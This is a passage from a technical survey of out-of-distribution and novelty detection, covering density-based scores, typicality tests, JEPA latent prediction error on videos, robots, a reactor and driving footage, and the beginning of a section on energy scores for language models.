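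VJE's likelihood is not fully normalized. Oji and Fieguth found that including the full normalization for the direction factor made training unstable and consistently led to collapse, so they left part of it out. The resulting density integrates to less than 1. Because the omitted part affected training, it depends on the network's outputs, and the shortfall can vary between images. Differences in score between images may therefore partly reflect the missing normalization.

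The score for a test image is the negative log-likelihood of its latent under the distribution inferred from that image, so a lower score means the image is more familiar. The table gives AUROC values for CIFAR-10 on the OpenOOD benchmark. The images similar to CIFAR-10 come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the very different ones show digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. VI-SimSiam, an earlier probabilistic model, represents uncertainty about each image with a single number.

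| Method | Similar images | Very different images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.894 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.918 |
| VI-SimSiam | 0.873 | 0.788 | 0.830 |
| VJE | 0.882 | 0.965 | 0.924 |

VJE did about as well as the best standard detector in the table, without using class labels. VI-SimSiam's result is low mainly because its AUROC on handwritten digits was 0.425, which is worse than random guessing.

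VJE's predicted variance was a poorer detector than its likelihood, with an average AUROC of 0.853. Among CIFAR-10 images, the average variance was 0.635 for those clearly separated from other classes and 0.663 for those closest to another class. The variance is higher for the second group, as it should be, but the difference is so small that the size of the variance is hard to interpret as an amount of uncertainty.

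AUROC measures only ranking, so it can't show whether VJE's probabilities are right. Oji and Fieguth nevertheless present the benchmark as a check on the probabilistic meaning of VJE's outputs.

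## Why low estimated density is an unreliable sign of unfamiliarity

In 1994 Christopher Bishop suggested fitting a density model to a neural network's training data and not relying on the network's answer when an input has low density under that model. By 2018, generative models of images were good enough to test this idea seriously. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2018) reported that Glow, a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10, assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images, or even the training images.

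The scores are negative log-densities in bits per pixel channel, so lower values, like lower energies, mean more familiar images. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits and house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 of these values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, and the density of a typical house number is higher by a factor with almost a thousand digits. A detector that flags high-energy images would flag house numbers less often than the animals and vehicles the model was trained on.

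The same reversal appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, in a variational autoencoder, and in Glow models trained on faces or on ImageNet and tested on house numbers. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows made almost no difference. A Glow trained on house numbers, however, does not give CIFAR-10 images higher density. Images of a single uniform color had the highest densities, at 0.589 bits.

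Some density models pass this test. JEM tended to assign lower density to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, though the separation was weak, and SADA-JEM separated the two well. But the reversal is common enough to need an explanation, and researchers have offered several, each with different consequences for a detector.

### Typical inputs are not the densest ones

A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is densest at its center, where its density is $e^{500}$ times as high as at a distance of 31.6, the square root of 1,000. Yet almost all samples lie close to that distance from the center, like the Gaussian latents described earlier. A ball with half the radius of another has only $2^{-1000}$ times its volume, so the dense region near the center is too small to contain a noticeable share of the samples.

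A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers high density but never generates anything like them. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that these images have high density without being typical of the model's samples. A detector should therefore test whether an input is typical, meaning that its negative log-density is close to the average, and flag values that are too low as well as too high.

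Their test takes a batch of $M$ inputs and flags it if

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right|>\epsilon$$

where $\hat H$ is the average negative log-density of the training data. Resampled batches of held-out familiar data determine $\epsilon$, here for a false alarm rate of about 1%. The test also works with unnormalized energies, because $\log Z$ appears in both terms and cancels.

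With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. It did poorly on harder cases. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. With Glow trained on faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR-10 images overlapped so closely that no threshold could have separated them.

The test also needs a batch of inputs, which is a problem for an alarm that must respond to a single input. A camera could supply ten consecutive frames, but the test assumes that the inputs in a batch are independent, and ten nearly identical frames contain little more information than one. Typicality explains how an input can have high density and still almost never occur, but not why images of house numbers end up in the dense region.

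### Densities depend on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that low density would be an unreliable sign of unfamiliarity even if the model had learned the true density. A density is an amount of probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it changes when one measures the same objects differently. As in the theory behind JEPA-SCORE, a map that stretches a short interval to three times its length divides the density there by 3.

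Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 1 and 3 cm, and the density over side length $s$ is twice as high at 3 cm as at 1 cm. Describing the same cubes by volume divides the density by the slope of $s^3$, which is 3 at a side of 1 cm and 27 at 3 cm. The ranking reverses, and the small cubes now have 4.5 times the density of the large ones.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For any density that is positive throughout a convex region, and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is a continuous, invertible change of variables after which every point's density equals its score. It needs to change only one coordinate, however many dimensions the data have. Another change of variables makes the density uniform, so a density threshold cannot distinguish any two points and a typicality test accepts everything.

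Requiring the latents to follow a set distribution does not help either. In two or more dimensions, a continuous, invertible map can leave a standard Gaussian unchanged while swapping the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier. Training a JEPA until its latents are Gaussian therefore does not determine which inputs lie near the center. JEPA-SCORE corrects for how the encoder stretches space to give a density over pixel values. But pixel values are also just one choice of coordinates, and they depend on camera sensors and image processing.

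In ordinary color coordinates, density can fail to distinguish unusual pixels. In a picture of mostly near-black pixels, about one pixel in 1,000 is white. The white pixels span a range of colors a thousand times smaller than the range of near-blacks, so the two groups have equal density. (The paper prints the white share as $1001^{-3}$, but its densities match only if the share is $1/1001$.) Neither a density threshold nor a typicality test flags the white pixels, the ones a person would notice.

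The proofs assume that the density of familiar data is positive everywhere. If the true density of CIFAR-10 were zero at every image of a house number, no invertible map could change that, and a perfect model would flag all of those images. Le Lan and Dinh correctly reply that even slight noise in the images makes the density positive everywhere, but the density at a house number would still be minute, and only an extreme change of coordinates could raise it above that of a CIFAR-10 image. Their argument rules out a general guarantee that low density identifies unfamiliar data, but it doesn't show that coordinates caused the result with Glow, which may be due to errors in the learned density.

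### Simple images get higher densities

House numbers are also visually simpler than most CIFAR-10 photographs, with smoother backgrounds and less detail. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) tested whether simplicity raises estimated density in general, including within a single dataset.

They estimated density differently for each type of network. For networks that turn an image into a vector, they measured how much the network stretches space around the image, as JEPA-SCORE does. For a flow, adding the density of the latent makes this estimate exact. For networks that predict pixels in sequence, they added up the log-probability of each pixel given the earlier ones. For a diffusion model released with dual score matching, the normalization technique described earlier, they integrated the slopes the model had learned.

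Each estimate ranks the CIFAR-10 test images from most to least dense. Lu and colleagues compared these rankings with two measures of an image's simplicity: how small its JPEG file is, and how little its brightness changes between neighboring pixels. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. iGPT applies a GPT-style network to pixels.

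| Model | Correlation with JPEG simplicity | Correlation with smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Diffusion | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| iGPT | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The models also produced similar rankings. Those from the diffusion model and PixelCNN++ had a correlation of 0.89, although the two networks have different designs and training objectives.

These correlations alone don't prove an error, because simple images might really have higher density in the data. To test this, Lu and colleagues trained new models on only the 10% of training images with the lowest densities, which were also the most complex. The new rankings had correlations of 0.80 to 1.00 with the originals for iGPT, Glow and PixelCNN++. They then trained each model on a single complex image, the one that all three original models had ranked last. iGPT's new ranking of the test set still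 had a correlation of about 0.95 with its original ranking, and Glow's correlation was 0.84 to 0.89. These models gave high density to simple images even though their training data contained none.

PixelCNN++ was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.13 after training on one image. It ranked images more by how closely they resembled that image, which is closer to what a detector needs. Before any training, the rankings from iGPT and PixelCNN++ were unrelated to their final rankings, while Glow's already had a correlation of 0.48 with its final ranking. Architecture may therefore explain part of Glow's behavior, but not iGPT's.

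DINOv2 did not fit the pattern on CIFAR-10. Its ranking correlated at −0.07 to −0.02 with those of iGPT, PixelCNN++ and the diffusion model, and at 0.42 with I-JEPA's. Lu and colleagues attribute this to enlarging tiny images for a network trained at much higher resolution. But they also enlarged the images for I-JEPA and the diffusion model, which still favored simple images, so something particular to DINOv2 must also play a part. On larger ImageNet photographs of eagles, DINOv2 agreed with the other two models (correlations of 0.54 to 0.57), and all three rankings followed JPEG simplicity (0.51 to 0.66). Because this test covered only one kind of bird, it is weak evidence that the exception disappears at high resolution.

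Given the I-JEPA result, a low JEPA-SCORE may indicate a cluttered image rather than an unfamiliar one. An alarm based on this score could flag a busy but ordinary street and miss an unfamiliar empty road.

The study also bears on an explanation that Nalisnick and colleagues gave in 2018. House numbers have nearly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. For flows that stretch space equally everywhere, an approximate calculation predicts higher density for data with lower variance. Making images grayer, which reduces their variance, did raise their estimated density.

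Lu and colleagues added faint noise to the house numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.0064 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.6 of 255 brightness levels. (They call 0.0064 the variance, but the pixel variances they report are consistent only with it being the standard deviation.) The overall variance rose from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, yet the densities of the house numbers fell below those of CIFAR-10. Variance therefore can't explain the anomaly in an ordinary Glow. In practice, a slightly noisier camera could affect a density-based alarm more than a change of subject does.

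### Comparing two densities

Dividing one density by another can cancel the parts that have nothing to do with familiarity. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) trains one model on familiar data and a background model on randomly altered copies of that data. The method treats an input as a combination of background and meaningful foreground, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains. If both models fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels in the ratio. For energy-based models, the log of the ratio is the background model's energy minus the main model's, apart from the constant described earlier, which doesn't affect how inputs are ranked.

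Suppose a picture of plain sky has an energy of 100 under the main model and 101 under the background model, while a picture of a busy street has 300 and 340. The sky looks more familiar if we use only the main model's energy, but the street looks more familiar if we use the ratio, because the main model's energy is lower than the background model's by 40 for the street and by only 1 for the sky.

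On DNA sequences, the ratio was almost independent of the share of the letters G and C, a background statistic that had influenced the plain density. Its AUROC of 0.755 was significantly better than the plain density's, though it still put about a quarter of the pairs of familiar and unfamiliar sequences in the wrong order. The objection about coordinates also doesn't apply to a ratio, because a change of variables divides both densities by the same factor. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that choosing a background amounts to guessing how anomalies are distributed. A background of randomly altered DNA may work for one kind of anomaly but not another.

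A file compressor can replace the background model. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) corrects the likelihood with an estimate of each input's complexity. A compressor that needs $L$ bits for an image acts like a model that gives it a probability of $2^{-L}$. Subtracting $L$ from the negative log-density in bits therefore gives a likelihood ratio without training a second network. The corrected score matched or outperformed existing detectors on a wide range of datasets. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends the idea to diffusion models, whose likelihoods also depend heavily on complexity.

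The correction may improve detection without removing the effect of simplicity. When Lu and colleagues applied a JPEG-based version to Glow, the corrected ranking of CIFAR-10 images still had a correlation of 0.96 with JPEG simplicity. This result is within one dataset, so it doesn't contradict the improved separation between datasets, but it means the detector could still score complex familiar images differently from simple ones. The choice of compressor probably matters too, because JPEG discards fine detail that a density model has to account for.

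### When a better density detects worse

Another remedy is to estimate the density of a network's features instead of pixels, since features can leave out noise and texture. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better fit to the features need not give better detection. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, to the features of an ImageNet classifier. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariances with an identity matrix, the fit got steadily worse and detection steadily improved.

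Their one-dimensional example shows how a better density model can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar data one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data scores inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model with its mean far to the left fits the familiar data badly, but it ranks inputs as less familiar the further right they are, which is the best possible order here and gives an AUROC of 0.92. The perfect model does worse because it gives −2 and 2 the same density, although unfamiliar inputs are almost never near −2.

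Li and colleagues conclude that a detector must estimate the probability that $x$ came from another source, which the density $p(x)$ does not measure. That probability also depends on the density of unfamiliar inputs, which familiar data do not determine.

### What familiar data cannot determine

The same example shows that no amount of familiar data can establish how well a ranking will detect unfamiliar inputs. If the unfamiliar inputs had mean −2 instead of 2, the training data would be identical, but the left-to-right ranking would have an AUROC of only 0.08.

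Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to detect unfamiliar data if it must handle all possible pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. Learning here means that the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every pair. The result holds for both error rates and AUROC.

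Where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, the choice that minimizes errors depends on how often unfamiliar inputs will arrive, which cannot be determined from the training data. Suppose a region contains 20% of all familiar inputs and 20% of all unfamiliar ones. Flagging the region reduces errors if most incoming inputs are unfamiliar and increases them if most are familiar.

Fang and colleagues show that out-of-distribution detection can remain unlearnable for common classes of neural networks even when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions never overlap. It becomes learnable under additional conditions, such as when there are finitely many possible inputs and the model class is rich enough. Their theory also supports some existing detectors, including the energy score, in particular settings, but they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

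Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data needed depend on the distributions. Detection is still impossible if we know only that the distributions don't overlap. It becomes possible if a known minimum distance $\tau$ separates them, or if one of them has a density that doesn't change too abruptly.

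If the distance is known, a simple algorithm can accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and false alarms become rarer as examples fill the familiar region. But filling that region can take a lot of data. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, it takes at least 3.9 billion examples to have one within 0.1 of every point. Distances also depend on the coordinates, so the condition fails if an encoder places familiar and unfamiliar inputs close together.

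### Unfamiliar or merely uncertain

Li and colleagues extend their criticism to detectors built on classifiers. Scores based on logits measure uncertainty about the label, and distances between features measure how unusual the features are, but neither measures whether the input comes from another source. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, close to chance, because the network had learned no features that separate dogs from cats. Logit-based scores can't recover that difference, since the logits are computed from the same features.

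Detectors can also flag familiar inputs as unfamiliar. ImageNet photographs that contain several objects make a classifier uncertain about the label, even though they come from the training distribution. Logit-based detectors separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, such detectors, including the energy score, had an average FPR95 of over 60%.

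Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier given both familiar and unfamiliar features, to see how much of the error better scoring could remove. Even with a very large DINOv2 network, the oracle's AUROC fell more than five percentage points short of perfect on a difficult ImageNet test. They call this shortfall irreducible, though a nonlinear classifier might do better. Existing detectors scored well below the oracle. Selecting the most informative feature directions closed much of that gap, but the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images worsened detection of others.

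Measuring epistemic uncertainty does not solve the problem either, because it shrinks as a classifier gets more familiar data, while unfamiliar inputs remain just as common. Adding a class for unfamiliar inputs trains the classifier to detect them directly, but this works only for inputs similar to the examples used to train that class. A network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its unfamiliar examples, could flag bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

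Li and colleagues consider any detector mistaken if it confuses uncertainty with unfamiliarity. This is too strict for a safety mechanism, which should catch inputs the model is likely to get wrong. If a photograph shows both a dog and a bicycle and the classifier must choose one label, it may be sensible to hand the case to a person even though the photograph is in-distribution. The more serious case is a network mistaking a dog for a cat, because the answer is wrong and the network's features give almost no sign of the error.

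## Prediction error in a joint-embedding model as a novelty signal

A JEPA trained on video predicts the latent representations of upcoming frames, which can then be compared with those of the actual frames. If the model has learned how familiar scenes develop, a large latent prediction error could mean that the input contains something new. Researchers often call this error "surprise", and computing it requires little beyond the trained JEPA.

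### From prediction to score

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, compute the error for V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting the latents of hidden parts of ordinary videos. An encoder $f$ first turns $C$ frames of context into latents, and a predictor $p$ guesses the latents of the next $M$ frames. Once those frames have arrived, a second encoder $g$, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's, computes their actual latents. The score is the distance between the two:

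$$S_t=\lVert p(f(V_{t:t+C}))-g(V_{t:t+C+M})\rVert_1$$

The second encoder processes the whole clip, but only its latents for the future frames are compared with the prediction. The error is the sum of the absolute differences, so a prediction of (1, 4) and an observation of (2, 2) give an error of 3. This is repeated along the video, and the errors are averaged or their maximum is taken. The same method works on a single frame if part of the image is hidden instead of the future frames.

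### Noise, blind spots and delay

A large error can come from a bad prediction or from an unpredictable world. Let $\hat z$ be the predicted latent, $z'$ the observed one and $\mu$ the average of the latents that can follow this context. With squared distance, the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat z-z'\rVert^2=\lVert\hat z-\mu\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert z'-\mu\rVert^2$$

More training data can reduce the error that comes from the model's inaccuracy, but not the error that comes from variation in the outcome. Suppose that at a familiar junction half the cars turn left, giving a latent of −1, and half turn right, giving +1. The best prediction is 0, and the squared error is 1 every time. On an unfamiliar road where the outcome never varies and the prediction is off by 0.2, the squared error is only 0.04. An alarm with a threshold between these two values would flag the familiar junction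 and miss the unfamiliar road.

V-JEPA has this problem. Garrido and colleagues report that its prediction error spikes when an object enters the scene, because the earlier frames give no sign of it. In one test, they filtered out such spikes by computing the error with several context lengths and keeping the lowest value.

The usual level of error also depends on the model's size. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that for one form of JEPA training, even the best encoder and predictor leave some risk. This risk is the sum of the squares of all but the $k$ largest singular values of a matrix that describes which observations follow which, where $k$ is the latent dimension. If the singular values are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the risk is 0.05 with two dimensions and 0.01 with three. An engineer who enlarges the latent space should therefore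 recalibrate the alarm threshold.

The prediction error cannot reflect anything that the encoder discards. If an intact pipe and a cracked one have the same latent, they produce the same error. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which JEPAs favored influential features and suppressed noisy or weakly informative ones. This helps the model ignore fluttering leaves, but it may also suppress a hairline crack, which rarely helps to predict the rest of the video.

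The error also can't be measured until the predicted frames have been observed. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) scored clips at 12 frames per second by predicting 36 frames from the first 12. The full score is therefore available three seconds after the prediction, when a car moving at 20 meters per second has traveled 60 meters. Predicting fewer frames shortens the wait, but a robot still has to act before it can measure the error in predicting that action's result.

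Prediction error can be measured only for the action the robot took. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, point out that training data usually include only one action per situation, so a model can fit the data and still be wrong about the alternatives. On three control tasks, models trained in the ordinary way predicted the effect of changing the action no better than a constant guess. A check before the robot acts needs another signal, such as disagreement among several predictors.

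Even a late prediction error is useful for correcting the model. The robot in *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) takes an action, measures the error and updates its model with one training step before planning again. This nearly doubled the success rate in a task of pushing blocks with unfamiliar shapes. The updates also shrink the error, so an alarm that uses the updated model could stop going off while the robot is still in an unfamiliar situation. Keeping a frozen copy of the model for the alarm would avoid this.

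### Impossible videos

The best-known evidence that prediction error can signal novelty comes from violation of expectation, a method psychologists use with infants. They show an infant a possible event and an impossible one and measure which one it looks at longer. Garrido and colleagues gave V-JEPA pairs of nearly identical videos, one of which broke a physical rule. In the impossible video, a ball might roll behind a screen and never reappear. The researchers counted the model as correct if its prediction error was higher for the impossible video.

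V-JEPA was right on 98% of pairs in IntPhys and 66% in GRASP, which both use simulated scenes, and on 62% in InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes. Guessing gives 50%. A similar model that predicts pixels and two large language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks. These figures are close to a best case because the researchers chose the context length that worked best for each physical rule, although using a fixed length lowered V-JEPA's accuracy only slightly. A smaller V-JEPA did not significantly beat untrained networks on GRASP's tests of collisions, solidity or constant color.

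Detecting novelty in a single video is harder than comparing a matched pair, because there is no twin to compare it with. In the IntPhys tests of whether objects persist, the impossible video's average error exceeded its twin's by 0.0078, but the errors of the possible videos had a standard deviation of 0.0157 because some scenes are harder to predict than others. If the scores are roughly normal, the reported statistics imply an AUROC of only about 0.65 for single videos. Using each video's maximum error raises this to between 0.71 and 0.86, depending on the physical rule being tested. On a private IntPhys test, V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online when videos were scored by maximum error.

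Other results have been weaker. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) found that V-JEPA's error curves for possible and impossible videos were so similar that noise could easily change which had the higher average. *IntPhys 2* (2025) is a harder benchmark. One of its scenes requires memory of a hidden ball across almost 200 frames, and V-JEPA's error was no higher when the ball failed to reappear. *Time-JEPA* (2026), which adds physical measurements to the training data, reached 57.8% on GRASP pairs, 2.2 points more than a model trained without the measurements.

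In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a model built for planning. They moved objects to random places partway through three simulated tasks. The model's prediction error rose significantly in each task, while a sudden change of color caused a smaller and statistically insignificant rise. They conclude that the model "reliably detects physically implausible events", but a higher average error does not show how many false alarms a threshold would cause. The weaker response to color may not hold in general. In a later test on one of the same tasks, Hristov and colleagues found that recoloring a still scene could raise LeWorldModel's average error more than giving the model the opposite of the action taken.

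### A falling ball and a fixed threshold

In most of these tests, the motion in the impossible event also looks unusual. Hristov and colleagues separated impossibility from unusual motion using simulated videos of a ball falling toward a platform that was either solid or split by a gap. The ball then either stopped at platform height or kept falling. Stopping is normal on the solid platform and impossible over the gap, and the reverse is true of falling. They scored 256 versions of each case with V-JEPA 2, using a single threshold they had set on 24 other versions.

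| Platform | AUROC for impossible events | Normal clips flagged | Impossible clips missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 0.083 | 100% | 45.7% |
| Gap | 0.882 | 37.9% | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.499 | 69.0% | 23.2% |

On average, stopping caused more error than falling, regardless of which was possible. The score therefore depended mainly on the ball's movement and only slightly on the platform. A researcher who tested only the gap would have reported that the detector worked well.

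These tests cover only one family of simulated scenes, but controls with other models and videos point the same way. Replacing a clip with a single repeated frame usually increased the error of a smaller V-JEPA 2, and shifting the colors of an entire clip lowered it. (The encoder in this test processed the whole clip before the program selected the context, so the prediction could draw on the frames it was supposed to predict.)

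Hristov and colleagues also tested DINO-WM, which predicts the latents of a frozen DINOv2 encoder, on a simulated pushing task. Its average error was 0.062 for a still scene and 0.112 for the same scene in different colors. When objects moved exactly as the action implied, the error was 0.219, and it rose only to 0.222 when the model was given the opposite action. Ordinary motion therefore added about 50 times as much error as a wrong action. A threshold low enough to catch wrong actions would also flag much normal movement.

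### Monitoring robots and a reactor

One remedy is to measure how unusual an error is for that machine. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) computes the Mahalanobis distance between a robot's prediction error and a reference set of errors from normal operation. This distance detected sudden events such as collisions with a payload. A second signal, which tracks the latents over a longer period, was better at detecting slow damage such as a weakening motor.

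Using a reference set has its own risks. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), latent prediction error classified about 91% of cases correctly at the best threshold. The Mahalanobis distance detected every OOD case at the same threshold but was prone to overfitting the calibration data.

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) trained a JEPA only on normal operating records from a small nuclear reactor, then added artificial disturbances to the temperature readings, heat removal and power. They compared four scores computed from the same encoder: latent prediction error, the largest prediction error over several excerpts, the drift of the latents, and the distance to the nearest neighbors among latents from normal operation. The nearest-neighbor score best balanced catching faults with accepting normal data, and it was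 the most consistent across fault types.

A nearest-neighbor score measures the distance from a new latent to the closest latent in a reference set of normal data, without using the predictor. If the normal latents are 0, 1 and 2, a new latent of 1.1 scores 0.1 and a latent of 5 scores 3. The score is available as soon as the encoder has processed the new data, and an event that is hard to predict but common in the reference set gets a low score. However, the score depends on what the reference set contains. The first ordinary startup may trigger an alarm if the set contains no startups, and a fault may go undetected if the set already includes an unnoticed example of it.

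Grosvenor and colleagues conclude that the reference set, the scoring rule and the threshold are core parts of the method, because the same encoder gave markedly different results with different scoring rules. They describe the experiment as a sanity check. All the faults were artificial, and simpler detectors also caught many of them.

### Asleep at the Wheel

A more demanding test used real driving footage. Companies that run fleets of cars record far more video than people can watch, so they need to find the few clips worth reviewing. In *Asleep at the Wheel*, Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026) tried to find these clips using latent prediction error. They froze a V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a small predictor on nuScenes, a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. They hid half of each picture, and the predictor used the latent of the visible half to predict the latent of the full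 picture. A clip's score was the average cosine distance between the predicted and actual latents.

The first benchmark contained 32 clips worth reviewing and 32 routine ones. The metric was average precision, which takes, for each clip worth reviewing, the share of clips ranked at or above it that are worth reviewing, then averages these shares. A random order scores about 0.50 here. Ranking by the JEPA score gave 0.89, which looks strong for a method trained without labels.

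But all the routine clips came from nuScenes, while 22 of the 32 clips worth reviewing came from two other datasets, Waymo and BDD100K. The datasets differ in their cameras, resolution and color processing. The JEPA score separated Waymo and BDD100K clips from nuScenes clips with an AUROC of 0.965. The average score was 0.103 on Waymo and BDD100K clips and 0.027 on nuScenes clips.

A detector that ranked all 22 outside clips first, followed by the nuScenes clips in random order, would have an expected average precision of about 0.90 without using any information about which clips deserve review. Recognizing the dataset is therefore enough to account for the whole result.

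Pavuluri and colleagues then tested the same trained predictor on 83 other clips, all from nuScenes, of which 20 were worth reviewing.

| Score | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| JEPA prediction error | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on labeled clips | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Longer clips, more frames per second and five times as much training data did not help. A predictor with random weights scored 0.30, so training added nothing useful for this task. During training, the prediction loss fell and then leveled off, while average precision stayed near chance.

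The last row comes from a logistic regression on the same frozen latents, trained on 437 labeled nuScenes clips from other scenes. Pavuluri and colleagues conclude that the latents contain the information a reviewer wants, but that the prediction error does not extract it. They suspect that the predictor mostly learns what all nuScenes footage has in common, since this lowers the loss more reliably than learning rare local details. The classifier's advantage depends on the measure. Six of its top ten clips were good, compared with three for the JEPA score, but its AUROC was barely above that of the nearest-neighbor distance.

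The evidence that the JEPA score fails completely within one dataset is also weak. With 20 positives, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.07, which is too large to distinguish a useless score from a weak one. On the 437 clips used to train the classifier, the JEPA score had an AUROC of 0.62 and an average precision of 0.32, compared with 0.21 for a random order, so it may carry a weak signal. Two people labeled the clips, and deciding which clips deserve review is partly subjective.

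The study also covers only one frozen encoder and one way of masking images. Averaging the latents over each image may have obscured small details, such as a pedestrian at the edge of the frame. A predictor of future frames might react more to sudden events, but Pavuluri and colleagues did not test one.

The score did well purely as an OOD detector, since Waymo footage comes from a different source than the training data. An engineer could use it to detect that a car has a new camera. But it failed to find unusual events on the road, which is what the first benchmark seemed to measure.

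### Keeping the source the same

Any claim that prediction error detects unfamiliar events therefore needs a test in which the familiar and unfamiliar cases come from the same source. Pavuluri and colleagues recommend drawing both kinds of clip from every dataset, so that knowing the dataset doesn't help classify a clip. The impossible-video tests largely meet this condition, because the two videos in a pair share a scene and a camera. The reactor test, which added faults to records from the same reactor model, does too.

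Taking all the test videos from one source isn't always enough to make a test reliable. The videos of the falling ball all came from one simulator, but a test restricted to the gap would still have been misleading. The tester also has to vary anything else that could affect the error, such as movement, color and scene difficulty, and report false alarms and misses separately for each condition. Averaging over the two platforms would have hidden that every normal stop on the solid one set off the alarm.

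Two comparisons that need little compute help to interpret the result. If an untrained predictor or a nearest-neighbor distance does equally well, the result is not evidence that the trained predictor helps. A classifier trained on labeled latents gives a rough estimate of how much useful information the encoder has kept.

Labeling is the main obstacle to a balanced benchmark. Pavuluri and colleagues could not build one because they had no comparable labels for Waymo and BDD100K. Without such labels, a tester can still measure the AUROC of the score for identifying the source dataset. If this AUROC is near 1, a good result across datasets is no evidence that the score detects anything other than the source.

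## Energy scores in language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, much as a classifier does for every class, so the energy score can be computed from these logits in the same way. Most researchers who use the score on language models want to detect wrong answers, which they often call hallucinations, whether or not the question resembles the training data.

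### From one token to a whole answer

Let $s_t$ be the text before position $t$ and $q(s_t,v)$ the logit of token $v$. The energy of a token is minus its logit, and the free energy is $-V(s_t)$, where

$$V(s_t)=\log\sum_v e^{q(s_t,v)}$$

The log-probability of the chosen token $y_t$ is $q(s_t,y_t)-V(s_t)$. The subtraction removes the overall level of the logits. Energy scores keep this level because higher logits may indicate more training on similar text. As with image classifiers, ordinary training does not determine the level, but one can train a model to use it. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) uses this freedom to build an energy function.

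A score for a whole answer must also combine the scores of its tokens. Dai and Du point out that the tokens' negative log-probabilities add up to an energy for the answer. But this sum grows with length, and "Paris" and "It's Paris" get separate energies even though they mean the same thing.

The usefulness of an energy score also depends on which tokens it includes. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) averages the free energy over the output of a language model playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The average had a correlation of 0.54 with how much the reward varied between attempts when it included only the tokens that state a move, but the correlation was indistinguishable from noise when it was taken over the reasoning text or the full response.

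### Autoregressive models as energy-based models

Models that generate one token at a time are called autoregressive. Researchers often contrast them with energy-based models, which can score a complete answer at once. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that each kind can be converted into the other. Suppose the energy of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is minus a sum of per-token rewards $r(s_t,y_t)$. The equivalent autoregressive model has the logits

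$$q(s_t,y_t)=r(s_t,y_t)+V(s_{t+1})$$

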